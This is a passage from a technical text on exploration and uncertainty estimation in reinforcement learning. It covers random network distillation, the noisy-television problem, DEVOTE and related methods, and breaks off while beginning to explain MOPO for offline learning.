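Bootstrapped DQN explores by keeping several estimates of value. Measuring only how unfamiliar a state looks takes less computation. When there are few states, the agent can count its visits to each one and add a bonus to the reward for those it has rarely visited. Counts are of little use with images, which hardly ever repeat exactly. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation (RND), which replaces the count with a neural network's prediction error.

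### How the bonus works

Random network distillation gives the same image to two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so it converts each image into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The predictor network learns to output the same numbers, training only on images the agent has seen. The bonus for reaching a state is the squared difference between the two outputs, and the agent learns from the sum of this bonus and the game's own reward.

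Suppose the target network outputs (0.4, −1.1) for a picture of a new room and the predictor outputs (0.1, −0.7). The bonus is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. After many visits the predictor outputs (0.4, −1.0), and the bonus is down to 0.01. A network tends to imitate another well only on inputs similar to those it has trained on, so the gap between the outputs indicates how much similar experience the agent has had, even though the outputs themselves have no meaning.

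Burda and colleagues checked this on handwritten digits. They trained predictors on a mixture of zeros and a varying number of images of one other digit, then measured the error on new images of that digit. The more examples of that digit a predictor had trained on, the smaller its error. In this test, ordinary training also did not generalise so well that the predictors copied the target network everywhere, which would have made the bonus vanish even in new states.

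RND is closely related to the random prior networks that Osband and colleagues added to Bootstrapped DQN. If every target is zero, the trained part of each head must learn the negative of its fixed random part. The predictor in RND does the same thing without the change of sign. Burda and colleagues therefore interpret the bonus as the variance of an ensemble trained to predict zero everywhere. This means RND takes little computation, but its bonus measures uncertainty about a function unrelated to the task, so unfamiliar wallpaper can earn as large a bonus as an unfamiliar door.

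The agent also counts future bonuses that it would earn after dying and starting a new game. If it didn't, dying on the way to a secret room would mean losing all later bonuses, so the agent would avoid the risk. It counts future points only until the current game ends, because otherwise it could collect an easy reward near the start, die and repeat. The agent therefore keeps separate value estimates for points and bonuses, and adds them.

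### Montezuma's Revenge

The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has 24 rooms full of traps, keys and locked doors, and its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda and colleagues trained agents on it for about two billion frames, ten times as many as in the Bootstrapped DQN experiments. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. With the RND bonus, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for the average human. The best earlier agent without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state scored 3,700. In a longer experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms and reached 17,500 points. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that saves promising game states and returns to them before exploring further, averaged more than 43,000.

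Agents that never saw the game's score still found more than half of the rooms, because picking up a key and opening a door leads to new observations. RND remains a standard tool. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) uses it for exploration in the same game.

On the other five games that Burda and colleagues tested, all with sparse rewards, the results were mixed:

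| Game | RND bonus | No bonus | Bonus for next-state error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. How it compares with other methods also depends on the choice of games. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) cites a comparison across the whole Atari suite in which RND did worse than simply adding trainable noise to the network's weights. Jiang and colleagues suspect that methods like RND have been overfitted to games with sparse rewards.

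RND also does not plan its exploration far ahead. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. To finish the level, the player has to open the two final doors, which means leaving two easier doors shut. Opening those easier doors earns points immediately, and the bonus for saving the keys is too small to make up for the lost points. The agent finds the right strategy only rarely, by accident.

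Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, the agent often began to interact with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus stays high in such moments because they are hard to reach and therefore remain rare in the agent's experience. This is harmless in a game, but the same bonus could draw a robot to the edge of a staircase.

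### The noisy television

The agent that scored only 400 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* also received a bonus for prediction error, but its predictor had to guess the target network's output for the next image from the current image and action. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent standing near a doorway could not know whether its next step would take it through. Its predictions there never became reliable, and it kept collecting the bonus.

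The problem is named after a thought experiment in which an agent with such a bonus finds a television showing static and never leaves it. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a blog post on the same research, describes an experiment in which the researchers put the agent in a simulated maze with a television that plays random channels.

A small example shows why the agent gets stuck. Suppose a single number describes what the agent sees. Behind a door it always sees 10, while a television shows 0 or 10 with equal probability. The bonus is the squared error of the agent's guess, and the guesses improve with practice:

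| Stage | Guess for the door | Bonus at the door | Guess for the television | Average bonus at the television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 36 | 2 | 34 |
| Midway | 7 | 9 | 4 | 26 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 5 | 25 |

At the start, the television's 34 consists of 25 from its randomness (aleatoric) and 9 from a guess that is 3 away from the best possible one (epistemic). The door's 36 is entirely epistemic. But the agent receives only the totals, which are nearly the same. Practice removes the epistemic part in both places, after which the television still yields 25 per look and the door yields nothing.

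One early defence was to predict only the features of the scene that the agent's actions can affect, which excludes a television on the far wall. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) recounts that this defence fails when the agent has a remote control, because its actions then change the channel.

### What a fixed target solves

RND's predictor receives the picture as input. The target network gives one fixed output for the picture 0 and another for the picture 10, and the predictor can learn both. The bonus at the television then falls to zero, just as it does at the door. Burda and colleagues also choose a predictor that can represent the target network, so the error does not come from a model too simple for the task. OpenAI concludes in its post that RND is "immune" to the noisy television.

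That is true for a coin or a television with a few channels, but too strong in general. If a screen never repeats a picture, the bonus falls only as far as the predictor can generalise from old pictures to new ones. The bonus may fall quickly for static, which all looks much alike, but could take very long to fall for an endless supply of different films. *Montezuma's Revenge* has a limited number of scenes, and most of its randomness comes from repeated actions, so good results there are weak evidence of how the method would handle such a screen. Prediction error can also stay high because training fails to find a good predictor that exists. Burda and colleagues list this as a separate source of error, and a fixed target does not remove it.

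### Rewarding disagreement or subtracting the noise

Another remedy keeps next-state prediction but calculates the bonus differently. In 2019, Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained several predictors and used the variance of their predictions as the bonus. After enough training, every predictor outputs 5 for the television. Each prediction is off by 5 every time, but the predictions are identical, so the bonus is zero. At a new door, the predictions might be 1, 4, 6, 8 and 11, which gives a bonus of 11.6. This approach requires several networks, and like Bootstrapped DQN, it works only if their predictions differ for states they have not been trained on.

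Mavor-Parker and colleagues use a single network that predicts both the next state and the variance of the noise around that prediction. The bonus is the squared error minus the predicted variance. For the television, the network learns to predict 5 with a variance of 25, so the bonus is 25 − 25 = 0. The training loss divides the squared error by the predicted variance and adds the logarithm of that variance. Raising the variance shrinks the first term but increases the second, so it lowers the loss only where errors stay large.

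The first test of the method used pairs of handwritten digits and no agent. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary predictor kept giving much larger bonuses for the random pairs, whereas the new network came to give both kinds the same bonus. In the next tests, agents explored small grid worlds with four or six rooms, and the measure was how many different states each agent visited. Without a television, the ordinary bonus and the corrected one worked about equally well. With a television that responded to the agent's actions, only the agent with the corrected bonus explored much of the grid.

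The correction depends on the guess improving quickly enough. For any given guess, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals that guess's average squared error, whatever caused the error. At the door, the first guess of 4 has a squared error of 36. If the predicted variance adapts faster than the guess, it will approach 36, and the agent will get no bonus for something it could easily learn.

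### Separating noise from ignorance in the Q-values

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu apply the separation to values instead of images. They train agents on some levels of a game and test them on others. An agent that cannot tell which level it is in cannot predict its return exactly, and the researchers count this uncertainty as aleatoric because further visits to the same state do not remove it.

Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE) uses several heads, each of which predicts the quantiles of the return. Suppose one head predicts quantiles of 2 and 10 for an action, and another predicts 4 and 12. The variance between the heads is 1 at each quantile, so the epistemic uncertainty is 1. The average quantiles are 3 and 11, and their variance of 16 is the aleatoric uncertainty. The agent adds a multiple of the square root of the epistemic uncertainty to each Q-value and takes the action with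 the highest total. Several copies of the agent collect data in parallel, each with a different multiple, to keep the data varied.

A 5 × 5 grid example shows why exploration should help on unseen levels. An ε-greedy agent and an optimistic agent trained from one corner and then had to reach the same goal from another. Both learned the best route from the training corner, but only the optimistic agent reliably found the best route from the new corner, because it had explored more of the grid.

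On Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, EDE's median score on the full range of levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, a distributional DQN without an ensemble. Bootstrapped DQN did worse than a plain DQN there, although it is competitive on Atari. A version of the EDE agent that explored according to total uncertainty performed significantly worse at test time than the version that used only the epistemic part, which is the most direct evidence for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. On Crafter, a survival game that builds a new world for every episode, replacing an existing agent's exploration method with EDE raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%. The main drawback is the extra computation for the ensemble.

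Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, object to agents that estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately and act on a weighted sum of them. The aleatoric part never shrinks, so over time it dominates the sum and the agent takes too many risks. Their agent represents both uncertainties in a single return distribution and subtracts its variance from the expected return. On two Atari games and a driving simulator, it outperformed agents that used only epistemic uncertainty, only aleatoric uncertainty or a weighted sum of the two. The agent with only epistemic uncertainty did particularly badly in the simulator, which penalises unsafe driving. But subtracting variance also makes an agent more cautious, so the driving score is not clear evidence of better exploration.

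### Evidential outputs and the dispute about them

Evidential outputs are meant to separate the two uncertainties with one network and a single pass. Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, build them into a distributional DQN. In the basic version of the method, the network outputs a best guess and three further numbers, v, α and β, from which it follows that

aleatoric uncertainty = β / (α − 1)

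epistemic uncertainty = β / (v(α − 1))

The epistemic part is therefore the aleatoric part divided by v. This means v acts like a number of observations, because the variance of an average of n rewards is the variance of one reward divided by n. With β = 32 and α = 3, the aleatoric part is 16, so the epistemic part is 4 if v is 4 and 0.4 if v is 40.

Stutts and colleagues compared their agent with that of Clements and colleagues on five miniature Atari games, with 25 repeats of 2.5 million frames. Their agent's highest episode scores were 1.7 to 2.1 times those of the other agent in four games and slightly lower in *Freeway*. However, they turned off the random repetition of actions because it interfered with their method. The same kind of noise trapped the next-state predictor in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the experiment is a weak test of whether evidential outputs can separate noise from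 ignorance.

The dispute is about v, because the training data contain no target value for it. For example, a network might predict a coin's chance of heads as a beta distribution. Beta(1, 1) represents complete ignorance, and Beta(1000, 1000) represents near certainty that the coin is fair, but both give heads a probability of one half. Some evidential methods score only this averaged probability, so the two distributions have the same loss after every toss. Other methods average the loss over the possible chances of heads. That average is lowest when the distribution shrinks to a single point, which means no epistemic uncertainty, however few tosses the network has seen. In both cases the reported uncertainty depends on a penalty term whose strength the designer sets.

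*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) showed that the proposed losses give a network no incentive to report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by the same three researchers, went further and concluded that there seems to be no loss that rewards faithful reports of epistemic uncertainty in the way that ordinary losses reward accurate probabilities. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) compared evidential outputs with the spread of predictions that would result from training on many fresh samples of data. The outputs did not match this spread for classification, regression or counts.

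This is consistent with the tests by Charpentier and colleagues, in which an evidential network was the only method whose epistemic uncertainty fell during training. Their network did not have to learn its equivalent of v from the loss alone, because a separate component estimated how densely the training data covered each region. Flagging unfamiliar states also only requires giving them higher numbers than familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues accept that evidential outputs can be useful for such rankings, but deny that their absolute size means anything. A ranking may be enough for exploration, since the designer can tune the bonus's weight, but not for predicting how large an error is.

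### Choosing which memories to relearn

Noise can also mislead an agent when it learns from its past. Prioritized experience replay, a widely used refinement of DQN, replays remembered moves more often when they have a large temporal-difference error, the gap between the current value estimate and its target. The robot's dock gives a reward of 10 four times in five, so the correct value estimate is 8. Even when the robot has that estimate, a memory of the dock failing has an error of 8. A memory from elsewhere whose estimate is off by 2 gets a quarter of that priority, although replaying it would correct a wrong estimate.

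*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (UPER) replaces the error with the priority

½ ln(1 + E / A)

where A is the aleatoric uncertainty. E is the disagreement within an ensemble plus the squared distance between the ensemble's average estimate and the target. The distance is there because an ensemble whose members all make the same mistake has no disagreement. The division by A reflects how much a memory can teach, since one noisy reward says less about the average than one precise reward. The priority approximates the information that the agent would gain from the memory.

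If the ensemble agrees on 8 for the failed dock, then E is 64 and A is 16, so the priority is ½ ln 5, or about 0.80. If the noise in the second memory has a variance of 1, that memory has an E of 4 and the same priority. UPER therefore reduces the effect of noise on priorities but doesn't eliminate it, because the target is a single noisy outcome and some of that noise ends up in E.

In the bandit experiment, five arms had the same average reward but increasing amounts of noise. Replay by temporal-difference error repeatedly chose the noisiest arms and neglected the most stable one. UPER chose noisy arms less often and ended with more accurate estimates, about as good as those from an ideal method given each estimate's true error. Priorities based on visit counts came in between. The gridworld had random rewards near the start and a much larger, guaranteed reward at the end. Replay by temporal-difference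 error concentrated on the random rewards, while UPER replayed later parts of the route and learned faster.

On 57 Atari games, UPER with ten heads had a higher median score throughout training than the competing agents. One competitor was an otherwise identical ensemble that used temporal-difference error, so the gain did not come from the ensemble alone. The improvements were large in games such as *Asterix*, and the losses in games such as *Breakout* were smaller. With only three repeats per game, results for single games are uncertain. In a timing test on *Pong*, the ensemble took 12% longer per iteration than a single distributional network when both ran on a GPU, and 60% longer when both ran on a CPU.

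## Repairing value uncertainty in deep networks: DEVOTE

Random network distillation measures how unfamiliar a single state looks. To plan ahead, an agent also needs to estimate its uncertainty about an action's value, which includes uncertainty about everything the action may lead to. Bootstrapped DQN estimates this with several heads and fixed random priors, but such agents do well in some environments and badly in others. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, a September 2026 study by Leander Diaz-Bone and colleagues, traces the inconsistency to three faults. The estimated uncertainty vanishes in gaps between data points, the random prior contaminates the reward, and the networks lose their ability to adapt. The study's algorithm, DEVOTE, includes a remedy for each fault.

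### Epistemic neural networks

DEVOTE uses a general format for uncertain networks set out in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021). An epistemic neural network takes an input x and an index z, which the agent draws at random. The output for the same x varies with z, and this variation is the epistemic uncertainty. If z is a number from 1 to 10 that selects one of ten separate networks, the result is an ordinary ensemble. But z can also be a list of random numbers fed into a single network.

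The format lets a network predict several outcomes jointly. Suppose a network predicts a 50% chance that a person will call a drawing a rabbit and a 50% chance that they will call it a duck. If the drawing is ambiguous, one person's answer doesn't help predict the next person's, but if the network merely lacks data, the first answer is enough to predict all the others. An epistemic network's prediction varies with z only in the second case.

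Osband and colleagues prove that a network can predict single outcomes well and still lead to decisions no better than random guesses, while accurate joint predictions, which cover several outcomes together, lead to nearly optimal decisions. They also added a small epistemic network to an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Together, the two networks made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 classifiers, with fewer parameters than two of those classifiers.

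DEVOTE's output is the sum of a trained network f(x, z) and a fixed random network g(x, z), as in Bootstrapped DQN with priors. The trained network f learns to cancel g wherever there is data.

### Confidence in the gaps

g determines how much uncertainty remains away from the data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues placed 150 training points in three tight clusters on a line from 0 to 10. An ensemble of ten networks showed little uncertainty between the clusters, where its predictions were wrong, and so did an epistemic network with the usual prior.

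The usual prior is a small network with random weights, and over such a range its output is close to a straight line. Suppose that for one index g(x) = 0.2x − 1, the data lie near x = 2 and x = 8, and the targets are 0. Then f must output 0.6 at 2 and −0.6 at 8. The simplest such function is the line 1 − 0.2x, which cancels the prior everywhere else too. If this happens for every index, no uncertainty remains in the gap. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) had found a similar fault in a common approximation to Bayesian networks, whose error bars were about as wide in a gap as at the data.

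Diaz-Bone and colleagues replace the random network with a sum of m random waves:

g(x, z) = √(2/m) Σ cos(ωᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Each index z has its own random frequencies ωᵢ and phases bᵢ, and DEVOTE uses 1,024 waves. With this many, the values of g at two points a distance d apart have a correlation of about exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale that the designer chooses to set how fast the waves vary. The correlation is 0.61 at one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. Cancelling the prior at one point therefore gives almost no information about its value three length scales away, so the uncertainty there stays high.

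They also tested the prior on eight public datasets, hiding the middle third of the points along one input variable. The AUROC measured how well each method's uncertainty separated badly predicted hidden points from ordinary ones. It was 0.844 for the wave prior, 0.749 for the usual prior and 0.734 for the ensemble. But the ensemble's uncertainty tracked the size of the error best, with an average correlation of 0.30 against 0.18 for both priors. A likely reason is that the networks with priors learned to cancel g without seeing the target values. Their uncertainty depended only on where the data lay, not on how hard the targets were to predict.

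### How the prior leaks into the reward

Value learning adds a second difficulty, because it relies on bootstrapping. With Q = f + g, the usual temporal-difference loss for one remembered move is

(r + γ[f̄ + g](s′, a′, z) − [f + g](s, a, z))²

where f̄ is a slowly updated copy of f. Collecting the terms in g gives

(r̃ + γ f̄(s′, a′, z) − f(s, a, z))², with r̃ = r + γ g(s′, a′, z) − g(s, a, z)

The trained network therefore learns from the altered reward r̃. Suppose a move earns nothing and γ = 0.9. If g is 0.5 before the move and −0.4 after it, the altered reward is −0.86. For another index, g goes from −0.2 to 0.6 and the altered reward is 0.74. If a table learned the values perfectly, these extra rewards would add up along a path to minus the prior's starting value, which is what f needs to cancel the prior. A deep network fits such irregular rewards imperfectly, and bootstrapping spreads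 its errors to other states.

DEVOTE divides the work among three networks:

- The base network b(s, a) has no index. It learns the value of the task from the real reward, with the target r + γ b(s′, a′).
- The corrector c(s, a, z) learns to output −g(s, a, z). The local residual, g + c, approaches zero where the agent has data and stays large elsewhere.
- The residual network h(s, a, z) learns how much of this residual lies ahead, with the target γ(g + c + h)(s′, a′, z).

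The old loss squares the sum of the two networks' errors, so errors of 0.3 in the base network and −0.3 in the residual network cancel and go uncorrected. The new loss squares each error before adding them, which gives 0.18. The paper calls this method temporal uncertainty difference (TUD) learning, and shows that with frozen targets and sufficiently flexible networks, any minimum of the new loss is also a minimum of the old one.

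Take three states in a row, A, B and C, where the corrector has cancelled the prior in A and B but left 0.6 in C. With γ = 0.9, the residual network learns 0.54 for B and 0.49 for A. So the agent in A has a signal about a state two steps away, much as it would with the uncertainty Bellman equation.

To test this part alone, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a half-trained policy for swinging up a pole on a cart and trained only the value networks for two million steps. They then compared the networks' predictions at 120 states, ranging from familiar to almost unvisited, with average returns from 16 simulated runs per state. Across the length scales tested, TUD learning had a higher AUROC for detecting unfamiliar states and a higher correlation between uncertainty and value error than the usual loss, which produced almost the same uncertainty everywhere.

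Both methods still predicted values badly in some rarely visited states. On Cheetah, a simulated running robot, TUD learning improved both scores only at length scales of 2.5 or more, so the choice of prior still matters with the new loss.

The final algorithm also passes back the absolute size of each residual. With signed residuals, values of 0.6 and −0.6 in two successive states nearly cancel (0.6 − 0.54 = 0.06), although both states are unfamiliar. Their absolute sizes add up to 1.14 (0.6 + 0.54). This improves exploration, but the result is now a sum of bonuses rather than a spread of plausible values. The sum overstates uncertainty on long paths for the reason that motivated the uncertainty Bellman equation. The paper describes RND as a simple instance of the same scheme.

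### Networks that stop learning

The third fault is loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn from new data. It differs from forgetting, which is a loss of performance on old data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated ant to walk. The ant's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the network's units became inactive over the run.

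Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, updated an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 observations and found that almost a million new observations did not repair the damage. They also trained a fresh network on a failing agent's data. It learned quickly, so the data were adequate and the fault lay in the failing agent's network. They remedied this by reinitialising part or all of the network at intervals while keeping the agent's memory of past moves. On a set of simulated control tasks, this raised the typical score of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, from 501 to 656.

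One sign of lost plasticity is a high share of dormant neurons, which Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) defined in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A neuron is dormant if its average absolute activation, divided by the average for its layer, is no higher than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, a neuron that averages 0.02 in a layer that averages 0.8 scores 0.025 and counts as dormant. In an image classifier, dormant neurons became rarer when the labels stayed fixed and more common when the researchers kept shuffling them. They also became more common in agents that learned from a fixed dataset, but not when the targets were fixed too, which suggests that moving targets matter more than changing data.

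*AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown. Dormancy is also not the only way that training fails. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three control tasks. Resets made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, but in the most difficult settings the main problem was diverging Q-values.

Optimistic exploration is especially exposed to this fault because its target moves whenever it succeeds. As the corrector cancels the prior in one region, the residual network and the exploring policy have to turn toward another. DEVOTE keeps them adaptable with soft resets, which move every weight θ part of the way toward a new random value θ₀:

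θ ← (1 − λ)θ + λθ₀

With λ = 0.5, a weight of 0.8 and a new random value of 0.1 give 0.45. The main experiments do this every 250,000 steps, and only to the residual network and the exploring policy, so the base network keeps what it has learned about the task.

In a U-shaped maze with no rewards, agents without resets accumulated dormant neurons and stalled, while stronger resets led to wider exploration. In one pair of runs, only the agent with resets had entered the second corridor after 500,000 steps. However, an agent with moderate resets still explored too little even though it had almost no dormant neurons left, so dormancy explains at most part of the poor exploration.

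### DEVOTE against four other agents

The complete agent has two policies. One maximises the base network's value, b. The other maximises b + |g + c| + h, averaged over the index, and collects all the data. This second policy is optimistic in the same sense as UCB1's bonus. A running estimate of the size of b keeps b and the uncertainty on a similar scale, so the weight on the uncertainty is 1 in every environment.

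Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DEVOTE with four agents, all built on SAC, in five environments with five repeats each. The first, plain SAC, explores only through the randomness of its policy. The second adds an RND bonus. The third uses Thompson sampling with random priors, in the style of Bootstrapped DQN. The fourth, SOMBRL, learns a model of the environment and receives a bonus where the model is uncertain. The original SOMBRL also trains the policy inside the model, but the version in this comparison did not.

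Three environments had no reward, and the measure was the share of possible states that the agent visited:

| Agent | DeepSea, 50 × 50 | Spiral maze | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| RND | Better than SAC | Failed | Better than SAC |
| Thompson sampling | Little gain over SAC | Good | Little gain over SAC |
| SOMBRL | Better than SAC | Better than SAC | Better than SAC |
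| DEVOTE | Level with the best rival | Best | Best |

Thompson sampling's weak result on DeepSea is consistent with the earlier success of random priors there, because the test conditions differed. The earlier agents had a treasure to find and up to 500,000 episodes, whereas these had no reward and 500,000 steps, or 10,000 episodes.

In the other two environments, the rewards led the agent into a dead end. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot earned reward for moving toward a goal, but a wall blocked the direct route. In PickAndPlace, a robot arm earned reward for lifting a cube and a large bonus for bringing it to a target some distance away. DEVOTE had the highest return in both. RND was the only other agent to solve AntMaze, but in PickAndPlace it moved the cube through fewer positions than plain SAC did.

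The researchers also removed one component at a time in the three environments without rewards. TUD learning helped in all of them. Resets mattered most in the spiral maze, where the unexplored region keeps moving. The wave prior mattered on Cheetah but much less on DeepSea, where each cell has its own input and almost any random prior can distinguish the cells. No single repair accounts for the results, which supports the diagnosis of several distinct faults.

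The main practical weakness is that the length scale has to be tuned for each environment. The researchers chose it from four candidates after a preliminary comparison of how well the agent explored with each one. The best value was 1 in the spiral maze and 7.5 on Cheetah, and the choice strongly affected how much of the environment the agent visited. Someone with a new task would have to repeat this search, which uses up some of the experience that good exploration is meant to save.

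Diaz-Bone and colleagues offer no guarantees about calibration or the speed of exploration. They tested only agents that receive the state as a short list of numbers, and they warn that a prior based on distance between inputs may not suit camera images. DEVOTE trains a corrector and a second policy in addition to the two large value networks that standard SAC trains, but they report no running times.

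### Ensemble uncertainty from one trained network

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, make deliberate use of the altered reward that DEVOTE tries to eliminate. Their method (UVU) trains a network u, separate from the one that learns the task, on an artificial reward calculated from a fixed random network g:

reward = g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′)

This is the prior's contribution to r̃ with the sign reversed. By construction, g is the correct value function for this reward. If the data cover everything the policy will do, u learns to match g. If not, a gap remains, and its square is the uncertainty.

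Suppose state A always leads to B, where the policy takes an action missing from the data. Let g be 0.5 in A and −0.2 in B, and let the untrained output of u in B be 0.7. With γ = 0.9, the artificial reward in A is 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68, so u learns 0.68 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.31 there. The squared gap between u and g is 0.81 in B and 0.66 in A, even though the data cover the action in A well. RND's predictor would match its target in A and show no uncertainty there.

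For infinitely wide networks, Zanger and colleagues prove that half the expected squared gap equals the variance of an ensemble of separately trained value functions. The proof also assumes a fixed dataset and policy, but both change as an agent explores.

Their experiment accordingly involves no exploration. An agent in a small grid world has to open a door of a given colour. The training data come from an agent that was competent at doors on two of the walls and acted almost at random for doors on the other two. Before each episode, the new agent may reject four of six colours, and it then has to attempt one of those left. On the largest grid, the average returns were:

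| Basis for rejecting colours | Average return |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.39 |
| RND bonus, passed back through a value network | 2.25 |
| The same, with the local RND error added to its output | 5.64 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 6.72 |

The difference between UVU and the ensemble of 35 was not statistically significant, but UVU needs far less computation. The plain RND agent did worse than random choice. Its value network learns bonuses only for actions in the dataset, so it never receives one for the missing actions that make a task risky. These results are about recognising tasks the agent is likely to fail, so they do not show whether UVU would explore as well as DEVOTE.

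### Using any uncertainty measure to decide when to explore

DEVOTE steers the agent toward uncertain states, whereas ADEU, the framework in *Uncertainty-driven Adaptive Exploration* (Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis, 2025), uses uncertainty to set how much the agent explores in its current state. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis argue that in some tasks an agent should first repeat what it knows and explore only when it reaches a state where it doesn't know what to do. A walking robot that has learned one good step gains little by varying that step, because it will probably fall before it can try a second. ADEU therefore draws each action from a distribution centred on the policy's choice, with a spread that grows with the uncertainty in the current state. The designer can use any measure of uncertainty, including visit counts, RND's error or an ensemble's disagreement.

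In a grid of 1,500 × 1,500 cells with a single safe path, ADEU with visit counts learned the path in 4,515 episodes. An optimistic ensemble needed 16,800, and agents with ε-greedy exploration or a count bonus never learned it. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis then tested six simulated robots with 15 repeats each, using TD3, another standard algorithm for continuous actions. The table gives the average reward during training for three of them:

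| Exploration method | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADEU, constant spread | 564 | 345 | 86 |
| ADEU, RND error | 745 | 1,072 | 313 |
| ADEU, ensemble disagreement | 413 | 1,134 | 512 |
| RND as a reward bonus | 1 | −2,658 | 85 |
| Optimism with an ensemble | 355 | 585 | 89 |

Using the RND error as a bonus ruined the ant's training, but using the same error to set the spread of the actions tripled the ant's reward compared with a constant spread. How an agent uses an uncertainty estimate can therefore matter as much as the estimate itself. A poorly suited estimate can also be worse than none. On three of the six robots, ensemble disagreement did worse than the constant spread, which doesn't depend on uncertainty.

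ADEU also solved DeepSea grids with sides of about 80, while its best rivals struggled beyond 60. That version of the agent could commit to going right for many steps in a row, which removes much of DeepSea's difficulty.

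## Avoiding uncertain actions when learning from fixed data: MOPO

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions, such as logs of human driving or hospital treatment, and has no contact with the environment until training is over. This avoids expensive or dangerous trial and error. But to improve on the policy that produced the records, the agent has to consider actions that the records rarely or never contain. If it overrates one, it cannot try the action and correct the estimate, as an exploring agent would. MOPO, an algorithm from 2020, addresses this by subtracting an uncertainty estimate from the reward.

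### Why a policy exploits its model's errors

Ordinary Q-learning does badly on fixed data. The target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) uses the highest Q-value in the next state, and for actions missing from the data the Q-values are guesses. Taking the maximum favors guesses that are too high, and bootstrapping passes them on to other states. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, measured the effect on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Over 18 datasets, SAC averaged 16, while a network that imitated the recorded actions averaged 50.

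Model-based methods train a network to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action, then use this model to train the policy. Typically, the algorithm starts from a recorded state, runs the current policy in the model for a few steps (a rollout), and trains SAC on both the simulated and the recorded steps. This lets the agent try actions that are not in the data, but it learns from the model's predictions, which may be wrong.

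Policy training searches for actions with high predicted returns, so it tends to select actions whose value the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 5, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 7.5. The overestimate can be larger in practice, because training compares far more than 100 plans and the model's errors tend to be larger far from the data. An agent with access to the environment would try the plan, receive 5 and use the result to improve the model. When the data is fixed, no new results come in to correct the error, and training keeps moving the policy toward the overestimated plan.

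### The penalised reward and its guarantee

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward inside the model with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error for this state and action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy in the model. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 2 for a familiar action, with a u of 0.1, and a reward of 5 for an unfamiliar one, with a u of 1.5. With λ = 1 the penalised rewards are 1.9 and 3.5, so the agent still prefers the unfamiliar action. With λ = 5 they are 1.5 and −2.5, so it prefers the familiar one.

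MOReL, a method from the same year, instead ends a rollout with a negative reward as soon as the uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that their softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to states that the data covers well.

The penalty has a justification in four steps:

1. For each move, take the true value of the next state that the model predicts, and subtract the true value of the next state that would really follow (both averaged over chance). Call the difference G(s, a). It is zero where the model is right.
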